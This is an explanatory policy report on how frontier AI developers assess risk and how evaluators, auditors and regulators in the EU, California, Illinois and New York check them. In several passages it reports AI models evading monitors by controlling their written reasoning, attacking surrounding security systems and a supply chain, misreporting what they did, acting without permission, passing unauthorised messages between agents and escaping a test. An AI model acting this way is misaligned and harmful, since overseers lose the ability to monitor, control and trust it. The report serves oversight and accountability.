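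The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But AISI's simulations, published after the release, found the 29.2% rate of unrequested supply-chain attacks. The two tests differ, so both results can be right. If OpenAI knew of AISI's result before the release, it should have explained in its reasons for going ahead why the risk was still acceptable.

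Monitoring was OpenAI's second defence against such behaviour, and one part of it had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal misconduct there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. Astra may have behaved better, or, if the flags depended on its written reasoning, the monitors may have missed more.

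In October, METR and Redwood Research announced they had found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups hadn't verified this. OpenAI had good grounds for restricting Astra's hacking abilities, but a weaker case that monitoring would catch Astra acting on its own.

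By contrast, OpenAI decided in September not to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. The evidence that changed the plan is therefore public, at least in outline. It is less clear that the decision concerned catastrophic risk, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as part of the normal course of business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users.

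### Anthropic's threshold and its change of policy

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns help with new ones.

Anthropic could safely treat the model as having reached CB-1 based on high test scores, since a mistake would only mean stronger safeguards than the model needed. But to find that the model was below CB-2, Anthropic needed evidence of something the model couldn't do.

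That evidence is difficult to get because testers have to replace the weapons work with harmless research problems of similar difficulty. If specialists using the model solved problems that similar specialists failed to solve without it, the finding should change. This result would be most convincing if Anthropic had decided beforehand how large a difference would put the model over the threshold, and had given the specialists enough time for a difference to appear.

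In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

Under the old pledge, the decision to pause depended on evidence about Anthropic's own model and safeguards. It now also depends on competitors, so a company with the same model and the same weak safeguards could pause or continue based on how its rivals were doing. A serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops while others don't, less careful companies may end up with the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

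A developer's lead is also hard to judge from outside. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic was far enough ahead to hold back its own strongest models for a while. Anthropic could have measured its lead differently and reached the opposite conclusion under the policy.

The Code makes no exception for competition. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable can't justify going ahead on the grounds that a rival already has. In Europe, Anthropic would therefore have to show that the risk from its own model was acceptable, however close its competitors were.

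## Outside evaluators and auditors

When OpenAI decided to release Astra, it was judging its own product, mostly on evidence it had collected itself. To check a decision like that, outsiders can test the model, review the company's reasoning, or check whether the company followed its framework. People often call all three "auditing", although they assess different things.

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran its own tasks on the model. OpenAI also gave METR a version with the guardrails removed and access to the model's raw chain of thought.

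A review starts from the company's argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. More testing of the model would not have exposed these gaps, though Anthropic's conclusion might still have been right.

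An auditor compares the company's records with its promises. This is the surest way to find out that a company skipped a test, but it may reveal nothing about whether the tests it did run were any good.

| Job | What the outsider finds out | Who must arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | What the model can do or tends to do | Signatories of the EU Code, with two exceptions |
| Reviewing | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Nobody |
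| Auditing | Whether the company followed its framework and the law | Large developers under the Illinois act, from 2028 |

California and New York don't appear in the table because they require only disclosure. SB 53, in AGORA's text, requires a large developer's report on each new model to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and a company that used none could comply by stating that.

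### External evaluation under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the AI Office's Code requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip this if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it searched early and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

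To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular danger, experience in testing models, and good information security, and they must agree to protect the developer's secrets. They are independent if they don't rely on the developer financially or operationally and the developer can't control their conclusions. A fee for one test presumably doesn't make an evaluator dependent, but one that earned most of its income from a single developer would be hard to call independent.

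The company must give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission. Otherwise, it could learn what the test contained and train the next model to pass it.

The Code requires the company to review its framework every year but doesn't require an outside audit of it. The company must also make someone responsible for "risk assurance", one of four roles described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). An internal assurance team can find serious problems, but its members work for the company they are checking.

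### How an Illinois audit would proceed

The Illinois General Assembly's act requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants developed mainly for financial statements, so auditors will have to adapt them.

The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the framework duty, including the reports on new models, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

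The auditor turns each duty and promise into criteria that records can confirm or contradict. "Testers will make 200 attempts to defeat the filter" is easy to check, but "we test our filters rigorously" is not, so it is harder for a developer to fail an audit if its framework is vague.

**Evidence.** The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor will usually have to work from samples. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 test records show a broken promise. A random sample of 50 has about a 35% chance of missing all 20, and a sample of 150 has about a 4% chance. These figures hold only if the auditor picks the records, because the company could leave out the bad ones.

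Financial auditors call an error material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The act requires the auditor to report "material deviations" but doesn't define them. A sensible definition, modelled on the financial one, would be deviations that could have changed the company's assessment of a risk or its decision to release a model.

The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company gave senior staff real authority over safety. It must describe the methods and information the auditor used. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

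An annual audit can go out of date quickly because a developer may release several models between reports. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. They would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

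### One finding and two questions

Suppose a company promises in its framework that testers will make 200 attempts to get past a model's biological weapons filter before every release. The company will release the model only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2% of attempts would succeed. It releases four models in 2028, and the records for three of them are complete. For the fourth, the testers made only 120 attempts by the release date and the other 80 over the following week. None of the 200 succeeded.

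The company didn't follow its framework. It could argue that the lapse was immaterial because the model passed in the end, but on the day of the release it didn't have the evidence its own rule required. Without a single success, 120 attempts rule out only success rates above about 2.5%, and the company needed about 150 attempts to rule out 2%. The auditor should therefore report a material deviation, and could recommend software that blocks a release until the test record is complete. Whether three correct releases out of four amount to substantial compliance is a matter of judgement, because the act doesn't define that term either.

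If the company makes all 200 attempts on every model in 2029, the auditor has no deviation to report, but the framework may still be inadequate. A filter that lets through 1% of attempts is within the company's limit, yet an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. That may be acceptable only if other safeguards would catch him.

The auditor can do this calculation but has no agreed standard for deciding whether the limit should be 2% or 0.02%, unlike an accountant, who can cite an accounting rule when they think a company has overstated its profits. An AI auditor who thinks a limit is too loose can offer only a professional opinion, which the act doesn't require.

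In Illinois, an auditor could raise the issue indirectly. If the company's public report claimed that the filter "reliably stops" people seeking help with biological weapons, the auditor would have to consider whether the claim was misleading, since the audit covers the ban on misleading statements. The 63% figure would be a good reason to think it was, unless other safeguards made up for the filter's weakness. But a company could avoid the problem by making a more modest claim and keeping the same filter.

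The EU's Digital Services Act more directly requires auditors to judge whether a company's measures are adequate. The largest online platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they create, and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The auditor must give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Auditors therefore have to do more than check whether the company followed its own rules, although the act gives no figure for how much risk is reasonable.

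Brundage and colleagues also want AI auditors to both verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against regulations and the industry's best practice, using measures the auditors choose. This is the right aim, but best practice alone is a weak standard in such a small industry.

### California's rules for auditors

California doesn't require AI developers to undergo audits, but on 9 September 2026 it enacted two laws about the people who perform them.

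AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. Under the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't check their own work or have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Their reports must describe any gaps in the evidence and anything within the scope that they didn't assess, which makes it harder to present a narrow audit as a thorough one.

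An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company could find it hard to criticise that company. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions, but the final law keeps only the one for people who leave the company to become auditors.

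SB 813 comes closer to addressing the problem of adequacy. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating *independent verification organizations*, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing how to measure them. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. These groups could eventually provide the standards that auditors lack.

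Developers don't have to use the designated organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody needs an audit to develop or deploy a model, and failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a company liable.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative told a committee that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without such standards would encourage questionable audits and create distrust. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, a supporter told the same committee that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements. The comparison supports auditing in general but doesn't answer the Chamber's objection, because financial auditors have detailed standards. SB 813's working groups are a better answer, provided they produce usable standards before the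 registry opens in 2029.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Because of the "or", a company could follow the accord by hiring outside testers, without ever having anyone audit whether it keeps its promises.

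Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had desks and equipment there and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material.

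Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs approval to publish its findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.
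- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's work is the most ambitious because it combines testing with a review of OpenAI's reasoning. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. If either claim is weak, OpenAI's safety case for using the model internally is weaker too.

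OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi finds this plausible. But he argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, because the projects are brief and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat or talk to whomever they like. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed also see the terms as a retreat from the pledge. The agreements improve on testing a finished model from outside, but they are not an audit.

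### Too few people and too little access

Even METR's arrangement at Anthropic may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and will miss problems in whatever they don't reach. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams. Bank examiners also work for the government and don't need the bank's invitation. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect.

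A team of six can still do useful work if it chooses a narrow question and explains what it left out. However, readers may mistake its report for an assessment of the whole company.

Access also depends on the developer's goodwill. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing by AISI, although the two had worked together before. An evaluator that expects to need future access has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

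Reviewers also depend on what the company chooses to show them. To review Anthropic's February report, METR saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That is far more than the public gets, but most of it came from Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

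### Who pays the evaluators

The METR-led investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI can't have welcomed the investigators' conclusions, so the credits don't appear to have made the report favourable. But without them, the investigators might not have been able to afford the work.

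Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a harder problem, because Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators objected to embedded evaluators doing substantial other business with the developers they evaluate.

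Financial auditing has a well-known example of a conflict of interest. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

Illinois's rule may be narrower than California's AB 1405, which explicitly covers business relationships. Illinois prohibits a "financial interest" between auditor and developer, which clearly covers owning shares but might not cover a joint business. It also forbids making the auditor's pay depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract has a similar incentive to please the developer. AB 1405 would be easier to use against an arrangement like Accenture's if Accenture performed an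 audit under Californian law.

Outside funding reduces the problem. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates* (2026), so it can afford to lose a developer's business more easily than a firm that depends on fees. Few other evaluators have that much money.

### Secrecy and publication

Developers have good reasons to want control over some information. A report that explains how to defeat a safeguard could help criminals, and attackers also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but the same attackers might try harder if METR held an unreleased model.

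Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment. At Anthropic, the embedded METR team doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. The drawback is that fewer people can check the team's findings.

A developer's control over what an evaluator publishes is harder to justify on security grounds when it extends to the evaluator's conclusions. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed in its first Frontier Risk Report, but they had no editorial control. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

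Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account may be the only evidence that managers ignored a warning.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, auditors who rely on interviews should ask to hold them in private and report whether the company allowed it.

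### Box-ticking

Critics of auditing fear that companies will write promises that are easy to keep and auditors will only confirm that the companies kept them. Illinois's act allows this, and an audit could even do harm if the public mistook a clean report for evidence that the model was safe.

Agreed standards would not fully solve the problem. In 2023, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of American public companies, found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The board deliberately selects many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still a poor result for a mature profession with detailed rules.

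The figure also supports checking auditors' work, since investors would not know about these failures without inspections. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke accreditation. California's agency will be able to remove auditors from its registry, but AB 1405 has it investigate reported misconduct and doesn't require routine inspections. The Illinois act has no equivalent, so an auditor there could do superficial work for years before anyone noticed.

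Even a narrow compliance audit can be useful. A company that expects an auditor to read its test records is less likely to skip a test or lose the results, and a reviewer would later need those records to judge whether the tests were adequate.

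## Reporting the assessment and answering regulators

Test records stay inside the company unless an auditor, an evaluator or a regulator asks for them. Everyone else depends on what the developer chooses or is required to report. California requires a short public report on each model, while the EU's Code requires a much longer one, mainly for the regulator.

| Document | Reader | Due |
|---|---|---|
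| Transparency report (California) | The public | By the model's release |
| Summary of internal-use assessments (California) | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |
| Updated Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office | Within five business days of a confirmed update; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

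### Public reports in California

A large developer's *transparency report* must summarise four things, which AGORA's text of SB 53 lists after the basic details that smaller developers must also provide. The company can include these summaries in a longer document, such as a *system card*, the technical report that developers usually publish with a new model. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail, so two reports could both comply but differ greatly in usefulness.

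| What the report must summarise | A bare summary | A summary a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments made under the framework | "We assessed biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks" | Names each test, the version of the model and the scenario it relates to |
| Results | "The model stayed below our thresholds" | Gives the scores, the number of runs and the thresholds |
| The extent of outside evaluators' involvement | "Two organisations took part" | Names them and describes their access, their time and any disagreement |
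| Other steps taken under the framework | "Our safety committee approved the release" | Explains what evidence the committee saw and which safeguards it relied on |

SB 53 "encourages" developers to match the industry's best practice in these reports but doesn't require it. A cautious lawyer might prefer to include only what the law requires, since each extra detail could turn out to be false.

The report is due when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a company can send a model to outside testers without publishing a report. A company that let twenty banks use the model in their everyday security work would have to publish one, even if it called the arrangement a preview.

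A "substantially modified" version of an existing model needs a new report too, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. A company that updates a model every two weeks could treat each update as minor and publish no new report for a year, even if the model changed a great deal over that year.

### Confidential summaries for the state

Developers send assessments of internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule if they tell the office in writing. The act doesn't define "reasonable". The schedule could affect how soon the office learns of a problem. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July. If training and testing count as internal use, a summary at the end of June could have covered the first messages before the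 attack, while a yearly summary might have arrived months after it.

The duty applies to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made none in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to send, though it might be breaking its own framework.

SB 53 is also vague about what the state should do with the summaries. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents and publish anonymised information about them every year from 2027, but the law has no similar requirement for the summaries. Only staff who need to see the summaries may have access to them, and they are exempt from California's public records law. Secrecy is sensible for a document about the weaknesses of an unreleased model, but it means the public can't find out whether a company's summaries were late, superficial or missing.

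### What New York adds

New York's amended act follows the same model from January 2027. Besides requiring a more detailed framework, it differs mainly in giving rule-making power to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over the contents of a transparency report.

New York could therefore require something like the right-hand column of the table above without passing another statute. A company that wrote one report for both states would then have a good reason to give Californians the same details.

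### The European Model Report

The AI Office's Code requires a signatory to explain its reasoning as well as its results. The *Model Report* must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
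- all test results relevant to the risks, with the methods of scoring and elicitation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

The second item is probably the most useful to a regulator. Suppose the company in the freight example writes that its case for release fails if its monitors miss more than one in ten staged attacks. In March it runs 100 staged attacks, and the monitors miss 30. The company has to update its report, and the AI Office can point to the company's own condition without first proving that the risk is unacceptable.

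A signatory must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These let officials see whether a model failed a task, refused it or cheated. But five samples are too few to reliably find uncommon behaviour. If a model cheated in 5% of its runs, five random samples would have only a 23% chance of including one of those runs. The Code lets the office ask for more than five samples, and it would need 59 for a 95% chance.

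The company draws the samples, so a dishonest one could choose favorable runs. The Code also requires the company to provide any run it knows of that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if the random draw missed it.

Serious incidents, near misses, new tools and better test methods can all require an update. The most capable models also need an update every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the company will release a more capable one within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. The last exception makes the choice of reference model more important, because one favourable comparison can exempt a company from several duties.

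A company does not need the AI Office to approve its report before releasing a model. It can deliver the report on launch day, or most of it up to three weeks later if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith and immediately receives an interim report with the reasons for proceeding. During those weeks, people may be using a model whose test results the regulator hasn't seen.

### Redaction

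California allows a company to redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so the Attorney General could later check whether the redaction was justified.

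A developer could easily justify removing from its report a prompt that defeats a biological weapons filter, but would find it harder to justify removing the filter's failure rate, which is of little use to an attacker trying to get past the filter.

The redaction rule has a larger gap. Because a transparency report contains summaries, a company can leave out an awkward detail without showing that anything is missing or explaining why. The rule is therefore more useful for the framework, which has to cover ten listed matters, than for the report on a model.

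The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that bind the signatory, so American secrecy rules could keep some information from European officials. The public gets less, because signatories commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "as necessary". Outside researchers can't check tests that aren't disclosed to them.

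### Who answers for the work

SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's internal governance but doesn't specify who should be responsible. Commitment 8 of the Code is more exact. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, and a signatory satisfies this requirement if it assigns them as follows:

- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
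- *Ownership* belongs to executives who run activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research or product. They also manage the response to serious incidents.
- *Support and monitoring* belongs to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or product.
- *Assurance* belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the work is adequate.

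Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement. For the largest, the important feature is that the second and third roles are separate. A head of product who wants to launch a model next week remains responsible for its risks, but another executive of equal rank must monitor how well that person manages them.

A clear division of responsibility might have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when staff on call advised that a test could continue even though its agents were probing the network. Under the Code, a named executive would be in charge of the response, and another would have reason to ask whether anyone had reassessed the risk. But naming an executive does not ensure that they will understand the warning.

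The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 concentrates on these four roles because it found that they most needed clarification. It interprets the wording and purpose of the Code, compares the Code's requirements with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist. The responsible people must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power, because without these a chief risk officer could be unable to rerun a doubtful test.

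The Code also requires a "healthy risk culture". One of its examples is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The example doesn't clearly cover employees who speak to outside evaluators. Two of the people OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs for doing so.

### The quality of published frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

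The second figure is more telling than the first. A company could dismiss a low score by arguing that SaferAI expects too much, since some of its criteria, such as a numerical limit on risk, go beyond what the laws require. The company would have more trouble explaining why it hasn't adopted a practice that a competitor already uses.

Still, the scores rate only the written frameworks, so they don't show how well a company tests its models or whether it follows its framework. A low score also isn't evidence that a company has broken SB 53.

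### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

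OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so a court could now have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. A year earlier, the dispute would have been about a voluntary promise. If the framework clearly required the safeguards for every High model, OpenAI broke the law even if its reasons were sensible. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

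Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, so if the wording reasonably supports both meanings, that practice would favour the Attorney General. But courts are also reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would help OpenAI. The first consideration seems stronger here, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have corrected it before the release.

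OpenAI had nothing more to do if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. But if it materially changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A statement in one model's safety report doesn't obviously meet that requirement.

Even on OpenAI's reading, its case depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI based that conclusion on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason for doubt, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of a threshold, especially one that nobody has defined precisely.

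The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Whatever the legal answer, OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute with a more precise rule. For example, its framework could have required the safeguards for every High model except those that completed fewer than 10% of a named set of tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. That would also have made it easier for OpenAI to prove that it had complied.

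### The states' letter to OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack drew in officials from American states that have no frontier AI law. Iowa Attorney General (2026) published a multistate letter to OpenAI, dated 4 August, in which officials complained that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states.

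OpenAI was testing an experimental model internally, although the Pennsylvania announcement describes the company as having "released" it in July. States without a frontier AI law would presumably have to rely on general powers, such as consumer protection, under laws that weren't written for judging risk assessments.

### The AI Office's first requests

Formal European enforcement began with the first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who is well placed to know because his firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.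 The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, published that weekend, which The Star mentions in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

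The safety questions went to an undisclosed number of advanced developers. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. Some reports give the impression that more than 30 companies received these questions, but Euractiv and Mondaq give that number for a separate set of requests about copyright and training data.

The companies had a legal duty to answer the letters, although accounts also differ on this. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to comply. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that answering a simple request is voluntary when it concerns certain *AI systems*, the products built on models, but different rules apply to the models themselves.

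According to Euractiv, a company that ignored the first request would risk a fine only after a second request. Neither Article 91 nor the relevant part of Article 101 contains that condition, so a company would be unwise to treat the first request as optional. The condition may reflect how the Commission intends to use its powers.

### Questions about the test incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' attacks before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had since asked both companies for more information. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this an investigation, but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had only requested information and had found no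 breach.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had answered the earlier requests, and officials were still analysing the replies. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

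The legal basis for any penalty is uncertain. Some legal experts argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to a model in testing, because the Act generally exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The official's reading makes practical sense, since an attack does the same harm whether or not the model was on the market. But if the duties begin only when a model escapes, the developer had no duty under the Act to assess the risk of an escape beforehand, when the assessment would have been useful. The Commission would have a simpler argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, if OpenAI had already put it on the European market, because the duties attached to a marketed model continue after its release.

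### From questions to fines

If a company's answers aren't good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the evaluation can include access to source code. The Commission can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a company for refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a request for corrective measures, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

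The European Commission is unlikely to fine a company quickly. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, covers how the Commission opens a case, gives the company access to the file and receives its written response to preliminary findings. These steps protect the company from a hasty decision in a field where experts often disagree. They also take time, so the company may have replaced the model before the case ends.

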